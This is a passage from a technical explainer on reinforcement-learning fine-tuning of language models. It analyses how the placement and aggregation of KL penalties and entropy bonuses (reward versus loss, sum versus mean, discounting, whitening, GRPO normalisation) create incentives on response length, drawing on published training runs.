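When k1 is used as a penalty in the reward, it subtracts 0.47β for the overused word and adds 0.92β for the underused one, so the policy moves back towards the reference. Combined with reward-to-go, k1 gives the full gradient, including each token's effect on the KL at later tokens. The early RLHF papers use this arrangement.

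When k1 is put in the loss, it has no effect on average. Its formula is log π − log π_ref, and log π_ref doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the reference model drops out of the gradient. Each update lowers the probability of the sampled token, and these changes average to zero. Raising β therefore adds noise but doesn't pull the policy towards the reference or create any length incentive.

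The derivative of k2 is ℓ_t g_t, which is the local part. Tang and Munos point out that k2 is therefore correct as a loss, even though it is a slightly biased estimate of the divergence. Yao and colleagues derive the same result and describe a version in the VeRL training library that logs the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) g_t, and its average is the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at each position. This divergence averages over the reference model's next tokens instead of the policy's. Most papers call it the forward KL and the usual one the reverse KL, though Tang and Munos swap the names. The forward KL becomes very large when the policy nearly eliminates a token that the reference uses, so k3 in the loss helps keep the stop token from disappearing, but the effect is noisy. If the reference stops 10% of the time and the policy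 0.1%, then r is 100 for the stop token, and the policy gets a very strong push towards stopping about once in every thousand visits to that position.

Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 in the loss incidental. The r − 1 term in k3 averages zero, so multiplying it by any number λ leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased. But the regularising effect is proportional to λ, and at λ = 0 the estimator is k1, which has no regularising effect in the loss.

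Putting k3 in the reward has the opposite of the intended effect on the two-word example. The penalty is 0.10β for the overused word and 0.58β for the underused one, so the update makes the underused word even rarer. k2 in the reward has the same problem. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the local gradient for k3 in the reward is, on average, that of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. These two nearly cancel near the reference model, so the local gradient does little to keep the policy there. The part of the gradient that comes from later penalties remains, because each later k3 still averages D(h). k3 in the reward therefore keeps the full length incentive while removing most of the local pull that would limit it.

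The table shows how much the choice between reward and loss affects the stop decision. It gives the stop probability at which the average update balances, assuming the continuation always adds 2 nats, β is 0.05 and nothing rescales the advantages.

| KL term | Equal scores | Longer response scores 0.10 higher |
|---|---|---|
| None, or k1 in the loss | stays at 10% | falls towards 0% |
| k1 in the reward | 45% | 10% |
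| k2 in the loss | 10% | 1.5% |
| k3 in the loss | 10% | 3.4% |
| k3 in the reward | rises towards 100% | falls towards 0% after any dip below 10% |

Real updates are noisy, so with k3 in the reward, the stop token's probability will almost certainly fall below the reference's 10% at some point. Once it does, the stop token gets a larger penalty each time it is sampled, which makes it rarer still.

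A developer can also put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. The loss term then supplies the part of the gradient that the reward term omits. The total gradient is correct for both k1 and k3, as long as the samples come from the current policy and the two terms have the same scale.

### Training runs with different estimators

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Differentiating k1 let the divergence from the reference grow over time. When they added a reward, training with k3 in the loss converged to the optimum for the forward KL instead of the Gibbs policy.

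The difference was hard to see when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with β at 0.001. Using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL as using the correct log-ratio gradient. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference, which is true of small departures in general.

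The estimators gave different results when the policy started far from the reference. In this test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. Putting k3 in the loss did little to reduce that divergence. The correct local gradient lowered it, and the full sequence gradient lowered it faster, especially with methods to reduce noise. This is good evidence that the later part of the gradient matters in a real language model. But the measured divergence is a total over each response, and the paper doesn't report response lengths, so shorter responses could explain some of the faster fall.

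Shah and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt, where the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other four.

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse for both models at every β, as one would expect if it pushes the policy away from the reference. k1 in the loss was unstable for Llama at every value except 0.1. For Qwen it was unstable at 1, and the paper contradicts itself about 0.1, listing it among the stable runs in the text and the unstable ones in a caption. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to noise, since the average gradient is zero.

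They then compared the two stable settings after 250 training steps. With β at 0.05, Qwen did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training hadn't covered. Llama also did better with k1 in the reward, but its average gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). So there's no consistent sign that the advantage is larger outside the training domain.

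Equal β doesn't guarantee an equally strong penalty, though. Both settings did worse as β rose, so a setting that restrains the policy less at the same β could do better for that reason alone. A comparison at matched KL or matched training reward would be more convincing. Shah and colleagues also found lower policy entropy with k1 in the reward and lower forward KL with k3 in the loss, but they say that neither measure explains the difference in performance.

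These results don't test the prediction that k1 in the reward shortens responses relative to k3 in the loss. The paper and its appendices give no response lengths, and the MATH runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens.

The name "KL penalty" in a paper or configuration file isn't enough to tell whether the term is in the reward or the loss. The appendix lists the relevant library settings for anyone auditing a run. In VeRL, `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` with `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` puts k1 in the reward. In OpenRLHF, selecting k1 as the estimator and leaving `use_kl_loss` unset does the same.

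### Why GRPO puts the KL term in the loss

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, made it common to put k3 in the loss. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response, so it needs no value function. It then adds β times k3 to the loss at each token.

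Putting the KL term in the loss keeps the advantage a plain comparison of scores and avoids a lot of noise. In the earlier example of a 400-token response, the total penalty after the first token has a standard deviation of about 0.20, against about 0.01 for the penalty on the first token itself. GRPO also has no value function to subtract the predictable part of the later penalties. If the developer mainly wants to keep the policy's style near the reference, the local part of the penalty does this with much less noise. Leaving out the later part may even be welcome, because it removes the KL penalty's length incentive.

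Dividing by the standard deviation is another reason for keeping the penalty out of the reward. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a prompt the policy gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles the scores. For a prompt it gets right 1% of the time, the division multiplies them by about ten. Yao and colleagues show that a penalty in the reward is multiplied along with the scores, while a penalty added afterwards keeps its size. Relative to the scores, a β of 0.01 applied after the division is therefore about half as strong as the same β in the reward for the first prompt, and about a tenth as strong for the second. To compare the β values of two training recipes, people need to know whether each recipe applies the penalty before or after the division.

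The effect can be much worse on prompts where all the scores are equal. Suppose a group has five correct responses, with total log-ratios of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats. Without a penalty in the reward, all five advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect. With k1 in the reward, the five rewards differ only by their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those small differences into advantages of +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. β cancels, so a coefficient of 0.001 gives the same advantages as 0.1. If longer responses tend to have larger totals, every prompt that the policy always solves or never solves pushes it towards shorter responses, with advantages as large as those from real differences in score. This follows from Yao and colleagues' formula for the standard deviation.

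GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also help explain their results. They trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems. GRPO with KL in the reward collapsed at all three sizes. Shah and colleagues found k1 in the reward stable, but they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The two sets of runs also differ in their models and response caps, so the division is a plausible but unproven cause of the collapse.

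Under GRPO, putting the KL term in the reward gives every token of a response the same whole-response penalty. Yao and colleagues also object that this hides which token caused the penalty. Using the total adds noise to a token's update but leaves its average direction the same, because penalties from before the token average out, as in the derivation above.

Their method computes the GRPO advantage from the scores alone, then subtracts β times the sum of log-ratios from the current token to the end. This restores the later part and its length incentive without the distortion from the division. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 96.1% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 90.2% with KL in the loss. On the harder 2025 AIME, the figures were 45.2% and 22.0%. But the 4-billion-parameter model solved only 42.2% of the AIME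 problems with the new method, compared with 50.9% with KL in the loss, so restoring the later part doesn't reliably raise accuracy.

They also tried k3 in place of the log-ratio in this sum. Since k3 is never negative, every later token adds a penalty in every sample, and they tried to correct for this by subtracting the average k3 times the number of tokens remaining. Accuracy fell on five of six benchmarks. They suspect the correction was too coarse, but it also isn't a proper baseline, because the number of tokens remaining depends on what the policy does next. Subtracting this term cancels the average penalty for writing more, which is the length incentive.

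### Training without a KL term

Some developers leave out the KL term, especially when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. A program that compares an answer with the known solution is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so keeping the policy near text that the reward model has seen is less important. Leaving out the term also saves the memory and computation for the reference model and leaves one less coefficient to tune. The case for leaving it out is much weaker in RLHF with a learned reward model.

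*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared response lengths with KL in the reward, KL in the loss and no KL term. The experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ and the smoothing parameter of the advantage estimate were both 1, so when KL was in the reward, penalties on later tokens counted in full. Response length grew most in the run without a KL term, which also had the best average score on three benchmarks.

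This result doesn't isolate the length incentive, because KL in the loss also held length back and has no such incentive. The likelier explanation for the run with KL in the loss is that the local part kept the policy close to a base model that writes short solutions. Hu and colleagues also report that both kinds of KL term slowed training. Accuracy and length grew together in these runs, so a policy that learns more slowly will also have shorter responses at any given step. Separating these effects would require comparing lengths at the same accuracy, and checking whether KL in the reward gives shorter responses than KL in the loss at the same measured divergence. Hu and colleagues compare each placement with no KL term and don't rank the two on length.

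Other 2025 recipes differ on whether to use a KL loss. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among those that dropped it and still did well. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. The Skywork-OR1 team tested the KL loss on a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. With it, the divergence soon fell almost to zero and accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off, so the team left the term out. A policy that close to its reference can hardly change its response lengths, regardless of the rewards.

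Newer results are mixed. In the 2026 experiments by Yao and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model did better on all six benchmarks with no KL term than with KL in the loss, while the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on all six. The developers of Prime-RL, a library for large-scale training, appear to have removed their KL loss entirely, according to Shah and colleagues.

The case for keeping a KL term is stronger when the policy trains on responses from a version of itself several updates old. This often happens in large systems, which generate responses with one copy of the policy while updating another. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles with responses 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a KL term, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, with β at only 0.005. When they trained the same model on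 code-reasoning problems with up-to-date responses, it did best without a KL term.

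## Summing, averaging, discounting and centring the per-token terms

A developer who keeps the KL penalty can sum its per-token terms over a response, average them, give later ones less weight, or subtract a mean from each. Some of these choices reverse the length incentive without any change in β.

### Sum or mean

A summed penalty equals the mean penalty per token times the number of tokens, so a fixed β weights the mean by β times the length. With β at 0.05, that weight is 2.5 for a 50-token response and 20 for a 400-token one. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends averaging for this reason, arguing that a sum can favour short outputs and that averaging makes β easier to tune across datasets and models. The paper trains a small model to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English documents. The reward covers the language and quality of the answer, and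 the penalty is the KL divergence from a larger, frozen teacher model, averaged over the answer's tokens.

The point about short outputs doesn't apply to the paper's own training code, which puts a k3 estimate in the loss and differentiates it directly. With this setup, even a summed penalty would give the stop token no credit for the penalties it avoids. Averaging instead changes how strongly the penalty pulls on each token, making the pull an eighth as strong in a 400-token answer as in a 50-token one. The paper controls runaway length separately, with a bounded length penalty in the reward.

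When the reward includes the averaged penalty, the policy can reduce the penalty by padding its response. Suppose a 100-token response has a total log-ratio of 4 nats, so its mean is 0.04. Adding 100 tokens on which the policy matches the reference model leaves the total at 4 and halves the mean to 0.02. With β at 5, the mean penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so the policy gains 0.10 in reward if the padding leaves the score unchanged. A summed penalty with β at 0.05 is 0.20 both before and after the padding.

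Adding a token with log-ratio ℓ to a T-token response with mean log-ratio m changes the mean by (ℓ − m)/(T + 1). An averaged penalty therefore falls whenever ℓ is below m. This will often happen late in a response if the policy departs from the reference mostly in the opening.

In the earlier example, with 0.2 nats per token for the first 30 tokens and 0.002 after that, a summed penalty favours a 50-token response over a 400-token one by 0.035. A mean penalty with β at 2.5 is 0.302 for the short response, the same as the summed penalty, but only 0.042 for the long one, so it favours the long response by 0.26.

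Averaging sampled log-ratios over a response's tokens can also reward the policy for departing from the reference model. The expected sum of log-ratios is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, but the expected mean can be, because the policy affects the response length used as the divisor. Suppose the reference model writes 50 and 400 tokens equally often, and the policy writes 400 tokens 78% of the time but otherwise matches it. The total log-ratio is +0.44 for a long response and −0.82 for a short one. Dividing by 400 shrinks the positive value far more than dividing by 50 shrinks the negative one, so the expected mean is −0.0027 nats, which gives the policy a small bonus instead of a penalty.

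If all scores are equal, 78% is the optimal share of long responses at any β. The bonus is only about 0.007 at β = 2.5, so noise could easily hide it, but it favours longer responses. Averaging the exact divergence D(h) at each position avoids the problem because its terms are never negative. *Distill Where the Student Goes* defines its penalty this way and warns that substituting the sampled token's log-probability isn't strictly equivalent when length varies.

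A small mean is also weak evidence that the policy's responses resemble the reference's overall. The paper shows that the KL divergence over complete responses is at most the length cap times the expected mean. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the two models' average scores differ by at most √(KL/2). With a mean of 0.02 nats and a cap of 400 tokens, the KL could be as high as 8 nats. The bound on the difference is then 2, which is uninformative because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. At this mean, the cap would have to be below 100 tokens for the bound to rule anything out.

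The Gibbs formula for the optimal policy applies only when the penalty is summed over tokens, as the paper acknowledges. Coefficients used with sums also aren't comparable to those used with means. For example, *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, averages the log-ratios in its DPO loss and sets β to 5.

### Discounting later penalties

A discount factor γ below 1 on the KL terms limits how much later penalties can accumulate. Suppose the policy diverges by 0.02 nats per token, β is 0.05, and continuing adds 350 tokens. The later penalties total 0.35 with no discounting, 0.096 with γ at 0.99, and 0.009 with γ at 0.9. With γ at 0.99, the total cannot exceed 0.099 for a response of any length.

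The discount must apply only to the KL terms. With γ at 0.99, a score that arrives 350 tokens later keeps only 3% of its value, so discounting the score would favour shorter responses when it is positive and longer ones when it is negative. The training code must therefore compute separate returns for the score and the penalty.

Lowering the smoothing parameter in generalised advantage estimation leaves the length incentive in the objective. It makes the update rely more on the value function, which still predicts the later penalties if it is well trained, but may hide the incentive if it is poor.

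At γ = 0, each token gets credit only for its own KL term. This is common in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own text and learns from a teacher's probabilities. The reward for each token is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is the usual KL reward with β = 1 and the teacher as reference. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust Region Policy Distillation* that summing these rewards brings "an inherent length bias as well as high variance", and that a common approach is to use the immediate reward instead.

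Immediate-only credit keeps the local part of the KL gradient and drops the later part. On average, k1 in the reward then gives the same update as k2 in the loss. In the earlier stopping decision with equal scores, the stop probability stays at the reference's 10% instead of rising to 45%. However, the penalty no longer discourages choices that lead to high-divergence text. For example, if the policy and the reference both use two openings equally often, the penalty favours neither opening, even if one leads to 2 nats of later divergence and the other leads to none.

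It also leaves decisions about stopping almost unpenalised. A decision to retry a problem is penalised only through its own log-ratio, even though Zhao and colleagues estimate that the next attempt typically takes 100–500 tokens.

As a compromise, Xie and colleagues' own method defines the return for each token as its own reward plus the average of the later rewards. In the example with 350 more tokens, continuing then adds a later penalty of 0.001, the average per token, instead of the sum of 0.35. They report that this return discourages both very short and very long responses.

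The average of later rewards can still be diluted, because easy text at the end improves the return of every token before it. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of this return. The full method scored 25.84 percentage points higher than standard distillation on the 2024 AIME, but it also sets a minimum for the token rewards and reuses each batch of samples for several updates.

### Subtracting a constant from every reward

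Adding a constant c to the reward at every token adds cT to the return of a T-token response. The policy can change this amount by changing the response length, as with the survival and termination biases in imitation learning.

Code that centres rewards can introduce such a constant by accident. Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty, that a 100-token response gets a final score of 1 and zero reward at every other token. The mean reward is 0.01 per token. If the code subtracts 0.01 from every reward, the response's return is 0. With the same score, a 50-token response would have a return of 0.5 and a 200-token response a return of −1. Each extra token lowers the return by 0.01, ten times the expected KL penalty per token in the example above. If the score were −1, the same procedure would raise the return by 0.01 for each extra token.

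PPO code for RLHF often includes reward whitening, which rescales the token rewards to a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces the results of the OpenAI code behind Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, covers it among the details of policy training. In version 0.8.3 of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the PPO code whitens rewards with `shift_mean=False`, which leaves the average reward unchanged.

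Keeping the average the same does not remove the constant. If the rewards have mean m and standard deviation σ, the whitened reward is

r/σ + m(1 − 1/σ).

The second term adds the same constant to every token's reward. In the 100-token example, σ is about 0.1, so whitening multiplies the score by 10 and adds −0.09 to every reward. The return is still 10 − 9 = 1, as intended, but each extra token now lowers it by 0.09, or 0.9% of the rescaled score. If whitening also set the mean to zero, the reduction would be 1%, so the setting removes only a tenth of the length incentive.

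The constant changes sign if σ is above 1, so changing the scale of the reward model can turn a penalty on length into a bonus. With a score of 30 instead of 1, the mean is 0.3 and σ is about 3, so whitening divides the score by 3 and adds 0.2 to every reward. An extra token then adds a reward equal to 2% of the rescaled score.

The effect is smaller when a batch mixes positive and negative scores, and it disappears when the rewards average zero. Developers who want to rescale the rewards can avoid the effect by dividing by σ without subtracting the mean or adding it back.

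Subtracting a constant from the advantages is much safer. Advantages already include the later rewards, so the constant shifts stopping and continuing by the same amount at each position and acts as a baseline. For example, the documentation of RLinf, a reinforcement-learning library, defines a token's advantage as the response's reward minus β times the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end. The code then normalises the advantages across the batch. If the advantage of continuing is initially 0.35 lower than that of stopping, subtracting the batch mean doesn't change this difference. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales it together with the differences in score, so the length incentive of the summed penalty remains.

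Some current libraries subtract an average KL. Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker training service, documents this adjustment:

adjusted advantage = original advantage + coefficient × (average KL − token's KL).

Each token here gets credit only for its own term, so the average acts as a baseline and creates no length incentive. The example configuration on the same page sets `kl_discount_factor` to 0.0, with a comment that 0 means no discounting. No discounting usually means γ = 1 and full accumulation, but the formula shows no accumulation. An auditor would need to read the code to see what the setting does.

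The order of operations matters if the code accumulates the terms. Suppose it subtracts the batch average from each term before summing without a discount. In the example with most of the divergence in the first 30 tokens, suppose also that the batch is split evenly between 50-token and 400-token responses. The average is then 12.78 nats over 450 tokens, or 0.028 per token, while a late token diverges by only 0.002. With β at 0.05, each late token receives a bonus of about 0.0013, so the extra 350 tokens add 0.46 to the longer response's total reward. Without centring, they would reduce it by 0.035.

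### Dividing the loss by response length

The loss also aggregates over tokens, which can create a length incentive even with no KL penalty. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token therefore has weight A/T in the update, where A is the response's advantage and T is its length in tokens.

Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, and −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For right answers with an advantage of +1, it reinforces short ones more. On average, the update increases A/T, the advantage divided by the response length, instead of A.

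These two effects cancel if the policy can only lengthen all its responses alike and length is unrelated to correctness, because the advantages in a group average zero. They don't cancel if the policy can tell partway through that its answer is probably wrong, because it then benefits from spreading the negative advantage over more tokens. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, drops the division by length, which its developers argued makes wrong answers grow longer. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation.

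When training is a regression, dividing each response's loss by its length T doesn't move the minimum. Zhang minimises the squared difference between each response's total log-ratio and (r − c)/β, where r is the response's score and c is a constant for the prompt. This difference is zero for every response at the target policy, so dividing its square by T leaves it at zero. In a policy-gradient method, the terms for individual responses aren't zero at the optimum and cancel only on average, so dividing each by its response's length disturbs the cancellation.

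The weights do affect a regression that can't fit every response exactly. At the same error, a 100-token response contributes ten times as much to the loss as a 1,000-token one, so a policy with limited capacity will tend to fit short responses better. Code that estimates the prompt's constant from a group of responses should also use these weights, which are 80% and 20% for a 100-token and a 400-token response. The result covers only Zhang's response-level method. In the token-level method, errors at different positions are uncorrelated, so the final score can replace a separate estimate of each token's value. Dividing by the final length breaks this property, because the length depends on tokens the policy hasn't yet written, so Zhang sums over tokens and averages over responses.

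Even in the response-level method, the weighted updates differ from those of ordinary policy-gradient training on the way to the target. When the policy generated the samples itself, Zhang shows that

E[(1/T) ∇log π(y | x)] = ∇E[1/T].

Adding a constant to every advantage normally has no effect on average, because the left-hand side would be zero without the factor 1/T. With this factor, a positive constant raises the average of 1/T and so favours shorter responses, while a negative constant favours longer ones.

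Putting k1 in the loss has no average effect when the code sums over tokens, but this identity means it does have one when the code averages within each response. It then has the same gradient as subtracting β from every advantage. This still doesn't hold the policy near the reference, but it pushes responses to become longer. With β at 0.05 and advantages around 1, the push is small but in the same direction in every batch.

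Practice still varies in 2026. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) describes an option that averages token losses within each response first. Xie and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens across the responses to a prompt, so every token in the group counts equally. The basic policy-gradient code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* multiplies each response's advantage by the sum of its log-probabilities and averages over responses, without dividing by length.

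The table compares the choices. Its figures for the KL penalty assume a divergence of 0.02 nats per token, a β of 0.05 and 350 extra tokens, except where it gives another example.

| Choice | Effect on length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the KL terms in the reward | Extra tokens cost 0.35 | Noisy credit for early tokens |
| Average the KL terms in the reward | Favours padding: 100 tokens of zero divergence halve the penalty on a 100-token response | Differs from the sequence KL and loses the Gibbs optimum |
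| Discount the KL terms with γ = 0.99 | Extra tokens cost 0.096 | Needs a separate return for the score |
| Credit each token with its own KL term only | Extra tokens cost nothing when the policy decides whether to stop | Ignores the later divergence a choice leads to |
| Add the average of later terms to the token's own | Extra tokens cost 0.001 | Easy text at the end dilutes the average |
| Subtract the mean from token rewards | With a score of 1 on 100 tokens, each extra token costs 0.01 | Becomes a bonus if the mean is negative |
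| Whiten rewards and restore the mean | In the same example, each extra token costs 0.9% of the score | The sign depends on the scale of the rewards |
| Subtract a constant from the advantages | None on average | Affects length if the loss divides by response length |
| Divide a policy-gradient loss by response length | A wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the push per token of a 100-token one | Updates no longer follow the expected score |
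| Divide a response-level regression loss by length | None at the exact target | Short responses dominate an imperfect fit |

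## Entropy bonuses and their effect on length

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy more certain over time. It can end up sampling nearly the same response every time and finding nothing new to learn from, a failure known as entropy collapse. Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus to prevent this. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution,

H(h) = −Σ π(a | h) log π(a | h), summed over tokens a,

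where h is again the prompt plus the text so far. Entropy is never negative, so a bonus in the reward pays the policy for every extra token. With 0.5 nats of entropy per token and α at 0.01, 500 extra tokens add 2.5 to the return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 2.5 corresponds to a 92% preference, so the bonus could outweigh a strong preference for the shorter response. The KL penalty in the earlier examples, at 0.02 nats per token and a β of 0.05, would take back only 0.5.

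In practice, developers usually put the bonus in the loss. There it can push length in the opposite direction.

### The same bonus in the reward and in the loss

On average, the next-token entropies along a response add up to the entropy of the policy's distribution over complete responses. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives the gradient of this total. With g_t as before for the direction that makes the token at position t more likely, it is

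−E[ Σ_t g_t (log π(y_t) + log π(y_{t+1}) + … + log π(y_T)) ].

The gradient of a per-token entropy reward splits in the same way as the KL gradient. The log π(y_t) term flattens the current next-token distribution, while the later terms credit each token with the entropy that follows it, which creates an incentive to write more. An entropy bonus in the loss omits these later terms, as does a KL penalty in the loss.

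Suppose that at some position the policy can only stop or write one particular word. It stops 10% of the time. If it continues, it writes 100 more tokens with 0.5 nats of entropy each, and the score is the same either way. A bonus in the loss pushes the stop probability up towards 50%, where the entropy at this position is highest, so it shortens responses. A bonus in the reward also counts the 50 nats that follow if the policy continues. The odds of stopping that maximize this reward are e^−50, so the policy almost never stops there. Both results hold for any positive α, because the scores are equal and nothing else opposes the bonus.

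An entropy bonus in the loss can also lengthen responses. The gradient of the entropy H with respect to the logit of token a (the raw score the model converts into a probability) is −π(a)(log π(a) + H), so the bonus raises the logits of tokens with a probability below e^−H and lowers the rest. In the middle of a sentence, the stop token might have a probability of one in a million. With an entropy of 0.5 nats, the push on its logit is then +0.000013, which adds up to about +0.005 over 400 such positions. At a natural ending where the policy stops 90% of the time and has one alternative, the push is −0.2. For a policy that usually stops at natural endings, the bonus therefore lengthens responses mainly by making it less likely to stop there.

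"Entropy" in a configuration file can refer to several different updates. The table assumes that the policy generated the samples itself and that the code sums over tokens.

| How the code applies the bonus | Flattens the current distribution | Credits later entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact entropy, differentiated in the loss | Yes | No |
| −log π of the sampled token, as a reward with reward-to-go | Yes | Yes |
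| Exact entropy, as a fixed reward with reward-to-go | No | Yes |
| Exact entropy, added only to the same token's advantage | No | No |
| −log π of the sampled token, differentiated in the loss | No | No |

If the exact entropy H(h) is used as a fixed reward, it is the same whichever token the policy draws at that position, so it acts as a baseline for that token and has no average effect on the current distribution. The bonus therefore loses the direct push towards varied choices that developers wanted from it. The entropies at later positions still count, so the length incentive remains. The version in the last row of the table fails because, like k1 in the loss, its gradient averages to zero.

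### The optimum with an entropy bonus alone

Now suppose the reward contains the score and the entropy bonus, with no KL penalty. The argument that gave the Gibbs policy works again, with every possible response weighted equally instead of by its reference probability. The optimal policy is

π*(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one.

At the optimum, two responses with equal scores have equal total log-ratios under a KL penalty, but equal probabilities under an entropy bonus alone. The entropy bonus therefore favours long responses, because there are many more of them. Suppose each position has e^0.5, or about 1.65, equally good continuations. There are then e^25 good responses of 50 tokens and e^200 of 400 tokens. If they all score the same, the policy writes 400-token responses e^175 times as often as 50-token ones. With an entropy coefficient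 of 0.01, the two lengths would be equally common only if the long responses scored 1.75 lower.

Counting only good continuations understates the problem, because the optimal policy also gives weight to nonsense. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about e^11.9 choices at each position. If nonsense scores 10 points below good text and α is 0.01, each nonsense response is e^1000 times less likely than a good one, but beyond about 90 tokens there are enough nonsense responses to outweigh this. The optimal policy would then write mostly nonsense, and nearly all of its responses would run to the length cap. Without a cap, Z(x) would be infinite as long as scores had a lower bound, so no optimal policy would exist.

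Shen proves a related bound on how much reward an entropy-regularised policy can lose. Apart from an optimisation error, the loss is at most α times the logarithm of the ratio of possible responses to optimal ones. With α at 0.002, a cap of 3,072 tokens and one optimal response, this comes to about 73. That is too large to be a useful limit when a correct answer scores 1, but the bound shows that the risk grows with both vocabulary and length. It assumes that every response has the same number of steps, so it doesn't describe the decision to stop.

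Real training starts from a fluent model and may never come near this optimum. The result is still a good reason to use an accumulating entropy reward only with something that keeps the policy near sensible text.

### Adding the bonus to a KL penalty

A KL penalty supplies that restraint, but the length incentive remains. With both terms in the reward, the expected return is

E[ s(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − (α + β) log π(y | x) ],

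since the bonus adds to the entropy part of the KL penalty and leaves the reference part alone. The optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(s(x, y)/(α+β)).

The exponent on the reference is below 1, so it flattens the reference distribution. Likely responses lose some of their lead over unlikely ones.

If α is 0.01 and β is 0.05, the exponent on the reference policy's probabilities is 0.83. Suppose the reference policy produces two lengths equally often, one 100 tokens longer than the other, and all responses have the same score. Assume also that its entropy is 0.5 nats per token and that, at each length T, it spreads nearly all its probability evenly over about e^(0.5T) typical responses. If N responses of one length share a total probability P, each has probability P/N. Raising these probabilities to the power 0.83 and adding them up gives P^0.83 × N^0.17. P is the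 same for both lengths, but the longer length has e^50 times as many typical responses, so its total is larger by a factor of e^(50/6), or about e^8.3. The optimal policy therefore produces the longer length about 4,000 times as often as the shorter one.

Real responses of the same length differ in probability, and flattening raises the relative probability of the unlikely ones most. If tokens were independent draws from the same uneven distribution, the factor would be larger than e^8.3. The typical-set calculation therefore probably underestimates the factor, although dependence between tokens makes the exact figure hard to know.

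Lowering the bonus coefficient α to 0.001 while keeping β at 0.05 reduces the factor to about 2.7. Raising β to 0.5 while keeping α at 0.01 gives the same factor, but it also makes the policy less responsive to scores. With α at 0.01, the longer response has to score 0.5 lower to cancel the bonus whatever the value of β, because its extra entropy is always 50 nats.

Flattening also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose the reference gives each of 152,000 unsuitable tokens a probability of one in a billion, or 0.015% in total. With an exponent of 0.83, that total rises to about 0.4% per position, before the score has any effect. A 400-token response would then contain nearly two unsuitable tokens on average, compared with 0.06 under the reference.

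The flattened reference resembles sampling at a temperature of 1.2, but the optimum with both terms normalizes probabilities only over complete responses. Ordinary temperature sampling normalizes them at each position, so a position with many continuations gets no extra weight. A developer who wants more varied text without this length incentive could drop the entropy bonus and use the reference model at a temperature of 1.2 in the KL penalty. Responses with equal scores would then have equal total log-ratios again, though the higher temperature would also change how often the reference stops.

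### Training runs that measured response length

Shen trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics, using GRPO alone, GRPO with a plain entropy bonus, and a modified bonus called AEnt. Shen put the plain bonus in the loss. For the first model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its coefficient was 0.002 and the response cap was 3,072 tokens.

Both kinds of bonus made responses slightly longer in the middle and late stages of training. Shen suggests that a less certain model tends to keep writing. That fits the calculation above, in which a bonus in the loss makes a decisive ending less likely. The extra length can't come from the policy collecting more entropy reward by writing on, because the loss doesn't credit a token for the entropy of later tokens. The bonus could also lengthen responses indirectly, by helping the policy discover longer solutions or by causing errors that it then tries to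 fix.

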